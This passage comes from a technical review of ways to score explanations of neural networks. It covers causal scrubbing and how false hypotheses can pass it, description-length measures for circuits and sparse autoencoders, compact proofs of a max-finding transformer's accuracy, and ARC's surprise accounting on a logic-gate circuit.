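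Chan and colleagues then loosened the hypothesis step by step. Letting the heads use the average behaviour of all the first-layer heads brought the score to 62%, and letting them also compare the last three tokens instead of one brought it to 76%. The researchers also found three first-layer heads that attend to earlier copies of the current token. Treating these as if they attended only to the current token raised the score to 86%, and adding special rules for quotation marks and a few common words raised it to 89%. The standard account therefore explains only part of how these heads work, which someone looking only at their attention patterns could easily have missed.

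### How a wrong hypothesis can pass

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tests the method on small artificial programs whose workings are known exactly. In the first test, a program adds four digits in a fixed order, and 24 hypotheses cover all the possible orders. If the program starts by adding the first two digits but a hypothesis pairs the first with the third, scrubbing makes swaps that preserve the wrong partial sum, so the total comes out wrong. The hypothesis with the true order had a loss of 0, compared with 68.2 for shuffled answers, and the loss rose with the number of steps a hypothesis got wrong.

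Other wrong hypotheses passed. The score depends only on the average loss, so if two inputs have losses of 1 and 1 and scrubbing turns these into 0 and 2, the hypothesis recovers 100%. One of the test programs behaves like this. Its task is to add up a list whose last number is always +1 or −1, but it makes a mistake and gives a total that is 2 too high. The hypothesis states, wrongly, that the program ignores the last number. Scrubbing therefore replaces this number at random:

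| Change to the last number | How often | Error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 2 |
| From +1 to −1 | 25% | 0 |
| From −1 to +1 | 25% | 4 |

The average error is still 2. Shuffled answers give an error of 6, so the false hypothesis scores (6 − 2) / (6 − 2) = 100%. This example is more convincing than another in the post, where the program does no better than with shuffled answers and the formula divides zero by zero. Such cancellation can happen only if the model makes errors, because scrubbing can't improve on a loss of zero.

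Chan and colleagues had described related failures themselves. Suppose an induction head adds 10 to the right answer's logit, another head subtracts 3, and the rest of the model adds 3. A hypothesis that cites only the induction head predicts the correct total of 10 but leaves out the other two mechanisms. Chan and colleagues expect such exact cancellation to be rare, although a researcher could produce it by adding parts that raise the score until it reaches 100%.

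A hypothesis can also give a model information it doesn't have. In another example, a model has to guess one bit of a number's hash, a scrambled code that it can't compute. On easy rounds a right guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1, so the model guesses. On hard rounds a right guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20, so it answers "I don't know" and scores 0. Under a false hypothesis, the model gives the correct answer on hard rounds. To scrub a hard round, the algorithm looks for other inputs with the same hypothesised output. Half of these are easy rounds on which the model happens to guess the hard round's correct bit. The model's average score rises from 0.25 points to about 2.6, because the choice of replacements reveals the answer.

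In the parentheses experiments, one version of the hypothesis about the third head scored 77%. Chan and colleagues made it more specific by splitting the head's input into several terms, and the score rose to 84%, although a more specific hypothesis should do no better. This happened because the terms were now drawn from different strings, which averaged out a misleading signal that they carry when they come from the same string. Chan and colleagues do not consider the improvement legitimate.

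### What the test can't tell apart

Causal scrubbing checks each node of the interpretation only by its inputs and outputs. If a single node stands for "sorts the list", the hypothesis passes whether the model sorts by quicksort or by mergesort. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* warns that this is easy to forget when one procedure seems obvious. In the discussion of the post, Buck Shlegeris, who co-authored causal scrubbing, replied that the limitation applies only within a node. If the interpretation divides quicksort into several nodes and the model uses mergesort, the hypothesis would fail the test. The post's authors agreed. A researcher can therefore make the test stricter by dividing the nodes further, as long as the hypothesis specifies what each piece does.

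The test also can't distinguish descriptions that agree on every input in the dataset. If the first die in the toy model could show only 1 or 6, "even" and "above 3" would always coincide, and both descriptions of A would score 100%. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, the online version of the work, also points out that swaps require an exact match. If a node stands for a continuous quantity, few inputs may share the same value, which leaves few swaps for testing the hypothesis.

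As with faithfulness, a hypothesis that cites the whole model scores 100%. The first hypothesis in Chan and colleagues' table does this by pairing the entire network with a single node, "is the string balanced?" It allows swaps only between outputs for strings with the same correct answer, which leaves the average loss unchanged.

The freedom to rewrite the model's graph makes this worse. The graph usually includes the calculation of the loss, and if a model never makes a mistake, its loss is zero on every input. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* notes that one could then replace the whole graph with the constant zero. The method can check an explanation proposed in good faith, but a program that searches for the smallest hypothesis with a high score could exploit all these loopholes.

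### Proposed repairs

The simplest repair is to compare losses input by input instead of on average. In the faulty sum example, the loss changes by 2 on half of the lists, so the average size of the change is 1 instead of 0, and the false hypothesis no longer looks perfect. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* reports that Redwood's researchers said they had started to look at individual losses.

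Causal scrubbing uses averages because part of what a network does is noise, and a comparison on every input would penalise a hypothesis for not explaining it. Under such a comparison, even the outputs of a network with random weights would need an explanation, though the network does nothing interesting. A commenter on the post objected that what looks like noise on one dataset may matter on another. A mechanism that the hypothesis doesn't explain might cancel out on average in testing and ruin the model's answers later. For an auditor, who worries about how the model will behave on new inputs, this objection seems to outweigh the inconvenience of explaining some noise.

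Penalising size would deal with hypotheses that cite everything. Redwood's researchers experimented with an automatic search that penalises a hypothesis for each dimension of the residual stream it cites. Chan and colleagues also mention limiting how much a hypothesis may restrict the swaps in total. In the dice example, a node for "first die above 3" leaves 18 of the 36 rolls to draw from, a node for the exact number on the first die leaves 6, and a node for the whole roll leaves only the roll itself. A limit on the total would stop a hypothesis from restricting the swaps this tightly at every node.

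The most ambitious repair lets an adversary add claims to the hypothesis. The combined hypothesis allows a swap only if both the original and the additions allow it, and the adversary tries to change the score as much as possible. In the induction head example, the adversary would add the head that subtracts 3. The predicted total would then drop from 10 to 7, showing that the original hypothesis had left something out. In the parentheses experiment, the adversary could require all the terms to come from the same string, and the score would return to 77%.

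However, this adversary can't expose the faulty sum, because whatever claims it adds, the replacement numbers are on average the same as the originals. The average error stays at 2. In the discussion of the post, someone suggested a harsher version that picks the worst replacement the hypothesis allows. If the last number always becomes +1, half of the lists have an error of 2 and half an error of 4. The average error is then 3, and the score drops from 100% to 75%.

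The adversary may rewrite the model's graph in a way that is incompatible with the original hypothesis, and Chan and colleagues know of no way to combine the two. They suspect that no efficient procedure can reject every false explanation. They therefore treat a good score as a reason to believe a hypothesis until someone finds a counterargument.

### Whether anyone can meet the standard

A commenter on Redwood Research's post worried that causal scrubbing is too strict about what counts as a circuit. Shlegeris disagreed. The method tests whether making all the allowed swaps together leaves average performance unchanged, as the hypothesis implies. If performance changes, the hypothesis is false as stated, though a false hypothesis can also pass this test.

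He was less sure how false the explanations were. A few months after publication, he wrote that he had been wrong to think he understood the percentages: "I don't really know what those numbers mean." He would have been inclined to accept an explanation that scored 95% as basically correct. With the scores they got, he thought the explanations might be good enough for safety work or nearly useless. He proposed judging explanations by what people can do with them, for example whether an explanation helps someone construct inputs on which the model fails.

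In a later review, Shlegeris said the work's main contribution was its negative results, which led his team to give up interpretability research. The induction heads had turned out to be more complicated than many people claimed, and the team got only mediocre results on the Mary-and-John task. He thought the lack of follow-up was because the method is tedious to implement and makes explanations look bad. It also takes a lot of compute, because the algorithm handles each path through the graph separately and the number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the interpretation. Another researcher replied that people had made some use of the method on very small models, where an explanation of how networks do modular arithmetic had held up well.

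Causal scrubbing is still influential. Geiger (2025) includes it in a general theory of causal abstraction, which also covers circuit analysis and sparse autoencoders. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models with mostly zero weights so that their circuits would be small and readable. They consider some variant of causal scrubbing necessary for full confidence in a circuit. Their own circuits don't pass such a test, because activations that supposedly had the same meaning were interchangeable on only some tasks, and replacing supposedly irrelevant activations with random values hurt the circuits much more than replacing them with averages.

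They nevertheless defend mean ablation as a substitute, because putting a model in an unusual state should hurt its performance far more often than help it. The test is therefore unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is. They also check that removing the circuit destroys the behaviour. This check reduces the risk of overlooking a module like M2 but doesn't eliminate it.

Some recent work follows Shlegeris's other suggestion by judging explanations by their usefulness. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to predict how edits to a prompt would change a language model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that read only the transcript. This approach avoids the question of what 72% means, because a prediction about an edited prompt is either right or wrong, but the study doesn't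 test causal scrubbing or any particular circuit.

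## Description length: size measured in bits

An explanation that cites 50 parts and keeps 90% of a behaviour is hard to compare with one that cites 200 parts and keeps 98%, because parts and percentages are different units. Description length converts both into bits. The idea comes from the minimum description length principle in statistics, which is to choose the hypothesis that allows the data to be written down in the fewest bits.

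### The two-part code

Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, illustrates the earliest version with points on a graph. A sender who wants to transmit the points first describes a curve and then lists how far each point lies from it. A straight line takes few bits to describe but leaves large errors to correct. A curve that bends through every point leaves nothing to correct, but it can have as many coefficients as there are points. The best hypothesis H for the data D has the smallest total

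L(H) + L(D | H)

where L(H) is the number of bits that describe the hypothesis, and L(D | H) is the number of bits that describe the data to someone who already has the hypothesis. An outcome to which the hypothesis gives probability P costs −log₂ P bits, so an outcome with a probability of 1/8 costs 3 bits. (Surprise accounting, another way of scoring explanations, adds up a similar pair of costs.)

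For a neural network, the data are the model's predictions and the hypothesis is the explanation. The sender names a circuit, then sends the information the receiver needs to recover the model's predictions from the circuit's. If the model draws tokens from a distribution p and the circuit predicts q, each token takes KL(p, q) extra bits on average, with logarithms in base 2. Suppose a 50-part circuit takes 560 bits to name and has a KL divergence of 0.10 bits per token, while a 200-part circuit takes 1,850 bits and has a divergence of 0.02.

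| Tokens to cover | Total for 50 parts | Total for 200 parts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 660 bits | 1,870 bits |
| 16,000 | 2,160 bits | 2,170 bits |
| 100,000 | 10,560 bits | 3,850 bits |

The smaller circuit gives the shorter description up to about 16,000 tokens, and the larger one beyond that. Measuring in bits puts size and faithfulness on one scale, but their relative weight depends on how many predictions the explanation has to cover, which someone has to choose. With enough predictions, even a tiny gain in faithfulness justifies many extra parts.

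The sum also gives little weight to rare errors. Naming each part of the 50-part circuit takes about 11 bits. If leaving out a part adds 5 bits to one prediction in 100,000 and none to the others, a description of 100,000 predictions is shorter without that part, even though an auditor might care mostly about that one prediction.

Measuring size in bits has a clear advantage over counting parts, because a count treats all parts as equally informative. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, point out that a network could in principle store a collection of texts in the digits of a single weight. A count would include that weight as one part, whereas a description length would include every digit.

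### The cost of naming parts

The simplest explanation is a list of k parts out of N. There are "N choose k" possible lists if order doesn't matter, and giving each of them a code of equal length takes log₂ of that number. When k is much smaller than N, the number of lists is close to Nᵏ / k!, and k! is roughly (k/e)ᵏ. This gives

log₂ (N choose k) ≈ k log₂(N/k) + 1.44k

where 1.44 is log₂ e. The receiver also needs to know k, which takes a few more bits.

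Naming 50 of GPT-2 small's 46,080 neurons and attention channels takes about 560 bits. Qwen 2.5 7B, one of the larger models Oskin examined, has 630,784, and naming 50 of those takes about 750 bits. The larger model has nearly 14 times as many parts to choose from, but naming each one takes only 3.8 more bits, because the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the number of parts in the model.

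In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues use a similar formula for models in which most weights are zero. They remark that specifying the positions of L0 nonzero weights among N takes about L0 log N bits. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights therefore has more possible arrangements of them, which they offer as a reason why it can perform better. Their expression grows correctly with N, but taken literally it overstates the number of bits needed, because it includes the bits for the order in which the positions are listed. For a million nonzero weights out of a billion, L0 log₂ N is 30 million bits, while specifying the unordered set takes only 11.4 million.

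The 560 bits name the 50 parts but don't describe what they do. English text compresses to very roughly one bit per character, so a 100-character sentence about each part would add about 5,000 bits, nine times as many as the names take. The 560 bits are also enough only if the receiver already has the model. A neuron in GPT-2 small has 768 input weights, 768 output weights and a bias. At 8 bits per number, sending the weights and biases of 50 neurons takes about 615,000 bits.

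Learned features also need a dictionary. For Li and Subramani's circuits in Gemma-2-2B, naming the 226 features takes about 2,800 bits and naming the 2,242 neurons takes about 18,300, so the features appear to save 15,500 bits. But the dictionary contains nearly two billion numbers, which take about 16 billion bits at 8 bits each. Even if the tenfold difference in circuit size is real, saving 15,500 bits per circuit would offset the dictionary only after about a million circuits.

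### Sparse autoencoders as codes

A dictionary looks like a better bargain if its purpose is to describe activations on a large amount of text. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat a sparse autoencoder as a way of sending a model's activations to someone else. For each token, the sender transmits which features are active and how strongly, and the receiver rebuilds the activation from the dictionary. If L0 features are active out of D, and each strength takes B bits, the cost per token is at most about

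L0 × (B + log₂ D)

Minimising only the number of active features favours ever wider dictionaries, since a wider one usually needs fewer active features for the same accuracy. The description-length formula also counts the extra bits that a wider dictionary requires for each active feature. Ayonrinde and colleagues give the example of an autoencoder for GPT-2 with 25,000 features, 65 of them active at a time, and 7 bits for the strength of each active one. Doubling its width adds one bit per active feature, so the change shortens the description only if the number of active features falls to 62 or fewer.

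They compare this autoencoder with two extremes. One sends all 768 activations directly. The other has a separate dictionary entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, so it needs only one active feature.

| Method | Calculation | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 768 × 7 | 5,376 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 65 × (7 + 14.6) | 1,405 |
| One entry per possible text | 1 × (7 + 1,999) | 2,006 |

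For the last row, Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits, which is 7 multiplied by 1,999. Their formula adds these two numbers, so the correct figure is 2,006. The autoencoder still has the shortest description, but by a much smaller margin. They acknowledge that the autoencoder also has an unfair advantage, because it captures only 93% of the variance in the activations while the other two methods are exact.

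None of these figures includes the dictionary. Ayonrinde and colleagues leave it out because the sender transmits it only once, however much text follows. This is reasonable for the ordinary autoencoder, whose dictionary has 19.2 million numbers. After about 39,000 tokens, the dictionary has saved as many bits as it took to send at 8 bits per number.

Ignoring the dictionary's size isn't reasonable for a lookup table, because the table grows with the text. Suppose the table has entries only for the activations that occur in a collection of a billion tokens. Picking out one entry takes 30 bits, so the formula gives 37 bits per token, far fewer than for the autoencoder. Once we include the 768 numbers in every entry, the table takes more bits than sending the raw activations. The dictionary's size is therefore negligible for sensible dictionaries, but it changes the result for the degenerate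 ones that the measure is supposed to rule out. Testing on new text would also reveal the problem, since most new activations wouldn't be in the table.

Ayonrinde and colleagues used images of handwritten digits to compare autoencoders of different widths that had the same error on held-out images. Narrow autoencoders with many active features learned small fragments of digits. Very wide ones with few active features learned something close to whole digits from the dataset. An autoencoder between these extremes gave the shortest description, and its features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. This is encouraging, but strokes are an unusually obvious answer, and nobody knows what the equivalent would be for a language model.

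Counting bits can also give a different answer from counting features when a dictionary splits one concept into several. Suppose concepts A and B each occur on 10% of tokens. A dictionary can have one feature for each, or three features for "only A", "only B" and "both". If a feature is active with probability p, stating whether it is active costs

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits on average. Applying this to both dictionaries gives:

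| Tokens with both A and B | Active features, two-feature dictionary | Active features, three-feature dictionary | Bits, two-feature dictionary | Bits, three-feature dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 8% (strongly related) | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

The three-feature dictionary always has fewer active features, but it takes fewer bits only if A and B occur together often enough. With nested concepts, sending "animal" and then, if needed, "bird" activates more features than using separate features for birds and for other animals, but it never takes more bits.

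A short and accurate code may still be hard to read. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) studies a toy case with three concepts and room for only two features. Giving one feature to concept B alone leaves out concept A. A feature that always reconstructs A and B together has a lower error whenever B occurs with A more often than without it. The better code then mixes the two concepts, and training a better autoencoder wouldn't change that.

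Mencattini and colleagues measure size by counting active features rather than bits, and their toy concepts don't overlap in activation space, though real ones may. They also tested nine existing measures of autoencoder quality on dictionaries for Google's Gemma. None clearly varied with size and error as their theory predicts for a measure of mixing. Either these measures don't track mixing or the theory doesn't describe trained autoencoders well, and the test doesn't show which.

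### Description length in parameter decomposition

When Bushnaq and colleagues train their parameter subcomponents, they penalise the number that matter at each position in a text. This penalty can't separate two unrelated jobs that happen to share a subcomponent. If one job matters at some positions and the other at different positions, one subcomponent is important at each position whether or not training splits it in two. They therefore added a second penalty, which grows slightly faster than the frequency of use:

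frequency penalty = Σ f(c) × log₂(1 + n(c))

Here n(c) is the number of positions in a batch of text at which subcomponent c matters, f(c) is that number as a share of all positions, and the sum runs over all subcomponents. Training uses a smooth approximation to these counts. Before dividing by the number of positions, a subcomponent that matters at 1,000 positions contributes about 9,970 bits. Two subcomponents that each matter at 500 positions contribute about 8,970 bits in total, so splitting saves about one bit per use.

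They also give an information-theoretic reason for the logarithm. Writing a subcomponent's numbers to b bits of precision leaves a rounding error of about 2⁻ᵇ. This error does some harm each time the subcomponent matters, so the total harm is roughly

n(c) × a × (2⁻ᵇ)ᵐ

where a is a constant and m depends on how quickly the output worsens as the error grows. Keeping the total below a fixed limit requires

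b ≥ (1/m) × log₂ n(c) + constant

If the harm grows with the square of the error, m is 2, and each doubling in use requires half a bit more precision. A subcomponent that matters more often takes more bits to describe and has to be included in the descriptions of more positions, so its contribution to the total description length has the form f × log f. The derivation assumes that rounding errors are equally harmful for all subcomponents, and harmless wherever a subcomponent doesn't matter. Bushnaq and colleagues say they chose the penalty largely by trial and error, so the derivation is more a rationale for the penalty than a proof that it is the right one.

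They use description length again to group subcomponents from different matrices into larger components. With k groups, each use of a group costs

log₂ k + α × (number of subcomponents in the group)

The first term is the cost of naming the group to someone who has the whole dictionary. The second represents the cost to someone who wants to understand a single position and has to inspect the matrices themselves. As with the autoencoders, the dictionary itself is free. Merging two equally common subcomponents lowers the total if

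α < (c / (1 − c)) × (log₂ k) / 2

where c is the probability that one matters when the other does. With 10,000 groups, two subcomponents that matter together half the time merge if α is below 6.6, and two that matter together 90% of the time merge if it is below 60. The number of components therefore depends on α, which Bushnaq and colleagues set by hand and didn't tune carefully.

They also say that a short description of the parameters in use is "merely a proxy measure" for the short description of the computation they want. Two sets of ten subcomponents can take the same number of bits to write down even if one set adds up its outputs and the other combines them in complicated ways inside the model's neurons. Predicting the output requires understanding those combinations, but no term in the penalties measures them directly. Bushnaq and colleagues say that a general measure of a subcomponent's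 computational simplicity is still an open problem.

### Adding the reader

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, try to fit all of this into one theory. They start from the two-part code:

L(behaviour) = L(explanation) + L(behaviour | explanation)

They call the first term complexity and the second faithfulness. Statisticians minimise the sum because they have only noisy data, but an interpretability researcher has the exact model and can measure any error directly. Gauderis and colleagues therefore set a maximum error and look for the least complex explanation within that limit. This replaces the choice of how many predictions to cover with an error limit, which is at least easier to state. They apply the limit to each component as well as to the final output, because otherwise someone could describe every component as "a mathematical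 function", which is true but useless.

They then bound the complexity from above by a sum of three costs:

wiring + components + interpretation

The description length has three terms. The first two are the number of bits needed to describe how the parts connect and the number needed to describe what each part computes. Anyone can measure these from the model once they agree on a code. The third is the number of bits needed to relate the parts to concepts the reader already has, so it varies between readers.

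Suppose a block of a network takes 10,000 bits to describe. Researchers split it into simpler pieces that take 4,500 bits, plus 1,500 bits for their wiring, which saves 4,000 bits. If readers need 5,000 more bits to make sense of the new pieces, the whole explanation is 1,000 bits longer. Gauderis and colleagues' parsimony criterion requires the bits saved in describing the pieces and their wiring to be at least as many as any extra bits needed to make sense of them.

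Few people have tried to measure the third cost. Gauderis and colleagues prove that it can be ignored if the code orders models exactly by how easy they are to interpret, with the easiest getting the shortest lengths, since any compression then improves the explanation. But a researcher who knew that order would already know which models are easier to interpret, so the theorem mostly shows what a good code would have to achieve. They argue that ordinary compression comes close to this, based on a conjecture that people can understand most of the important behaviour of a capable system and on examples in which compressed models were readable.

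### The choice of language

The main objection to description length is that it depends on the language used. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) points out that even an extremely complex object has a very short description in a language built for the purpose. Naming the 26 heads of the Mary-and-John circuit out of GPT-2 small's 144 takes about 95 bits, but a code could reserve the single digit 0 for that circuit. Even without a special code, a reader who has studied Wang and colleagues' paper can identify all 26 heads from the phrase "the Mary-and-John circuit".

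Ordinary numbers have the same problem. Abudy and colleagues write weights as fractions, so 0.1 is simple (1/10) and 0.02234 is complex (1117/50,000). But 0.1 has no exact representation in a computer's usual binary format.

The classic reply is the invariance theorem. For any two general-purpose programming languages, the lengths of the shortest programs that produce the same data differ by at most a constant, because a program in one language can begin with a translator for the other. With enough data, the constant becomes negligible. But *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) notes that the constant can be arbitrarily large, and Grünwald says the theorem is of little use for small samples. A 560-bit list of parts is a very small sample, and a translator could easily be longer than the list.

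A more useful reply is that we must choose the code before seeing the answer. Short descriptions are scarce, so if one code names every set of 50 parts in 560 bits, another can save 10 bits on at most about one set in a thousand. Choosing a code in advance therefore means guessing which sets will turn up. The safest choice is to give all sets of the same size descriptions of equal length, because this makes the longest description as short as possible. Grünwald describes a refined version of the principle that extends this idea to whole families of hypotheses and removes the arbitrary choice of code. However, its simple form applies only to families that meet certain mathematical conditions, which explanations in English do not meet.

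Other researchers take the code from the network or its training. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) gives a solution a shorter code if a larger share of the possible parameter settings produce nearly the same predictions. If a thousandth of the settings do, the code is about 10 bits long.

Another option is prequential coding, which *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) recommends for studying fine-tuning. The sender transmits the data piece by piece, and the receiver trains a model on what has arrived so far, so the sender never has to transmit the model. Early pieces take more bits because the receiver's model is still poor. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that the number of extra bits, compared with using the finished model from the start, is an upper bound on a description length for the trained parameters. The length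 still depends on a choice of language, now made through the training algorithm. Both approaches also measure the complexity of a whole network, while an explanation has to name parts and describe them.

An arbitrary code can still be useful if it is sensible and fixed in advance. Abudy and colleagues started with a small network that handles matched parentheses perfectly and takes 113 bits in their fraction code, then let a search algorithm modify it. When the search minimised total description length, the resulting network still took 113 bits, and its loss on new strings was only 0.1% above the optimum. When the search instead penalised the absolute size of the weights, the network grew to 753 bits and its loss was 7.5% above the optimum. These networks are tiny, but the code helped the search find solutions that worked on new data, which there would be little reason to expect if the choice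 of code were only a matter of taste.

A practical way to test a comparison between explanations is to repeat it in several reasonable codes. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) suggests something similar for short strings, where the hope is that natural programming languages give roughly similar complexity values. If the description of a 50-part circuit stays shorter than that of a 200-part one whether the code lists parts individually, layer by layer or with their weights, the comparison probably doesn't depend on the code. If including the dictionary in the code reverses the order, as it can for learned features, the result depends on whether the reader already has that dictionary.

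## Proof length and surprise accounting

A list of parts can be only 560 bits long and still not be enough to work out what the model will do. Two other measures score an explanation by what one can derive from it. A compact proof uses the explanation to derive a guaranteed minimum accuracy, and surprise accounting measures how much of a coincidence the behaviour still seems given the explanation.

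### Turning an explanation into a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random seed, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one attention head, no MLP blocks and about 8,300 parameters. Their average accuracy is 99.92%.

Analysis of one model found a simple mechanism. The attention head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies what it attends to. Given 5, 17, 40 and 12, it attends almost entirely to 40, so the model outputs 40. The order of the numbers has very little effect.

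To score this explanation, they turned it into a proof that the model's accuracy is at least b. The proof consists of a program that calculates b from the weights and a mathematical argument that the program's result never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. They then scored the explanation on the length of the proof, approximated by the number of arithmetic operations the program needs, and on how close b is to the true accuracy.

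A program that always returns 0 requires no computation and guarantees nothing about the model's accuracy. At the other extreme, a program can run the model on all 64⁴ (16.8 million) sequences and return the exact accuracy. This requires no understanding of the model but takes about 2⁴⁷ operations.

Understanding the model allows shortcuts. The head's output is a weighted average of what it would copy from each position. Gross and colleagues use this to show that the model must be right on (5, 17, 40, 12) if it is right on certain simpler sequences, such as (5, 5, 40, 12) and (17, 17, 40, 12). These have the same largest number and the same last number as the original, and at most three different numbers. The program therefore goes through combinations of three numbers instead of four. Its work grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, so they call this the cubic proof.

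The next shortcut uses the finding that the attention a number gets depends on its size and barely on the last number in the sequence. The program can therefore group all small enough numbers together, assume the worst case for them, and check only pairs of numbers.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
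| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, with cruder algebra | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, with a simplified attention pattern | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |

The last column shows how many values one would still have to look up to know the model's behaviour completely, if the proof is right about the model's structure. With no explanation, this is 64 logits for each of the 64⁴ inputs, or 2³⁰ logits in total.

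The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than checking every input, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. Making the proof another 16 times shorter lowers the guarantee by 25 points. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and found that those that used more understanding were generally shorter. One exception is the last proof in the table, which leaves about half as much unexplained as the ordinary sub-cubic proof but is longer and guarantees slightly less.

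The fourth row shows that the score also depends on how well the proof is written. That version finds the worst case for two parts of the calculation separately, so a number that appears in both parts can take a different value in each. Moving the second part's average into the first removes much of this inconsistency and doubles the guarantee, with about the same proof length and the same number of unexplained dimensions. A low guarantee may therefore come from a poorly written proof even when the explanation is good.

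### Small errors that add up

Gross and colleagues describe a proof as an ablation that replaces the unexplained parts with the worst possible values. Mean and resampling ablation use typical values instead, and the difference is large when there are many small errors. Suppose 10,000 errors of 0.01, each equally likely to be positive or negative, affect a logit. Their total is typically about 1 because they mostly cancel, but it is 100 if they all have the same sign. In these models, the logit of the number that the head copies exceeds the others by about 22 on average, so a total of 1 is harmless. But a proof has to allow for a total of 100 unless it can rule that out.

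This happened when they tried to shorten the proof further. The table of how strongly each number attends to each other number is a product of several matrices, and simplifying the finished product causes only a small error. Simplifying each matrix before multiplying would save more work, but the worst-case error would be orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof would guarantee almost nothing. The only way they knew to show that the errors cancel was to multiply out the matrices, which was the work they wanted to avoid. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

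A proof is very hard to fool as a test of explanations. A false explanation of these models can only lead to a weak guarantee, because the guarantee holds however someone arrived at it. In causal scrubbing, a false hypothesis can score 100% if its errors cancel. Nobody can write the answer into the program either, because the argument has to cover all possible weights. But the guarantee covers only the stated property. A model with a proven accuracy of 95.3% could still be wrong on nearly 800,000 of the 16.8 million sequences, and those errors could include a backdoor (a hidden response to a rare input).

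The method is far from practical for language models. GPT-2 small's 50,257 tokens form about 10¹⁴ combinations of three, and the argument that reduces four numbers to three depends on the model having one layer and no MLP blocks. Gross and colleagues left MLP blocks and more complex tasks to future work. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for evaluating any causal explanation of a model and cites two later papers on the method. However, a general recipe for writing such proofs doesn't remove the problem of accumulating errors.

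### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded the work on compact proofs, doubts that such guarantees will ever be workable for large networks. In June 2024, it proposed an alternative in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. A heuristic explanation assumes that unexplained parts don't interact in some harmful way until someone points out a reason to think otherwise, whereas a proof has to show that they don't. In ARC's example, no one had yet been able to prove that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but treating the digits as random gives that estimate at once.

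A heuristic explanation of the largest-number models, by Gabriel Wu, roughly follows the cubic proof but estimates the error terms instead of assuming the worst. Its estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees. They can also be wrong, so ARC needed another way to tell good explanations from bad ones. Its answer was to count bits of surprise, log₂(1/p) for an event with probability p:

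total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation

The first term counts how often something in the explanation works out for no apparent reason. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour remains given the explanation. They correspond to the length of a proof and the tightness of its bound, but both are in bits, so one can add them.

ARC illustrates this with a circuit of logic gates. Eight true-or-false inputs feed two halves of the circuit. Each half has seven AND or OR gates in a tree, with NOT gates on some of the connections, and a final OR gate combines the results. The circuit looks random, yet it outputs TRUE on all 256 possible inputs.

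1. **No explanation.** Each output could equally well have been FALSE, so each TRUE is 1 bit of surprise. The total is 256 bits.
2. **The final gate is an OR.** This could have been an AND, so noticing it costs 1 bit. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, which leaves 256 × log₂(1/0.75) = 106.25 bits. The total is 107.25.
3. **The NOT gates follow a pattern.** The halves have 15 pairs of matching connections. In the eight pairs next to the inputs, exactly one connection has a NOT gate. In the other seven, both have one or neither does. Each pair could have gone either way, which adds 15 bits. Matching signals in the two halves now tend to be opposites. The correlation is −1 at the inputs and halves at each layer, because a matching pair of gates keeps it if one is an AND and the other an OR, and loses it otherwise. At the final gate it is −0.125. This raises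 the chance of TRUE to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125 and leaves 91.17 bits. With the 16 bits for the explanation, the total is 107.17.
4. **The AND and OR gates follow a pattern too.** Wherever one half has an AND, the other has an OR. This adds 7 bits for the seven pairs. The two halves now always give opposite answers, and an OR of two opposites is always TRUE. No surprise is left in the behaviour, and the total is 23 bits.

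The third step lowers the total by less than a tenth of a bit, but the fourth depends on it. Someone who adds one observation at a time and keeps only those that clearly lower the total could easily stop at 107.25 bits.

### How this differs from description length

ARC compares total surprise to the Bayesian information criterion, a statistical score that adds a penalty for each free parameter to a measure of how badly a model fits. Total surprise also resembles the length of a two-part code, but the two can differ greatly. The shortest description of the circuit's behaviour is "always TRUE", which takes a few bits and leaves nothing to correct. In surprise accounting, this description explains nothing because it restates the 256 coincidences without deriving them from the circuit.

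The pattern in the gates also has opposite effects on description length and surprise. The circuit has 45 yes-or-no choices (15 gates and 30 places for a NOT), and the pattern fixes 23 of them. This shortens a description of the circuit from 45 bits to 22, plus a few to state the pattern. In surprise accounting, the pattern adds 23 bits of surprise, since a random circuit would have it only once in about eight million tries.

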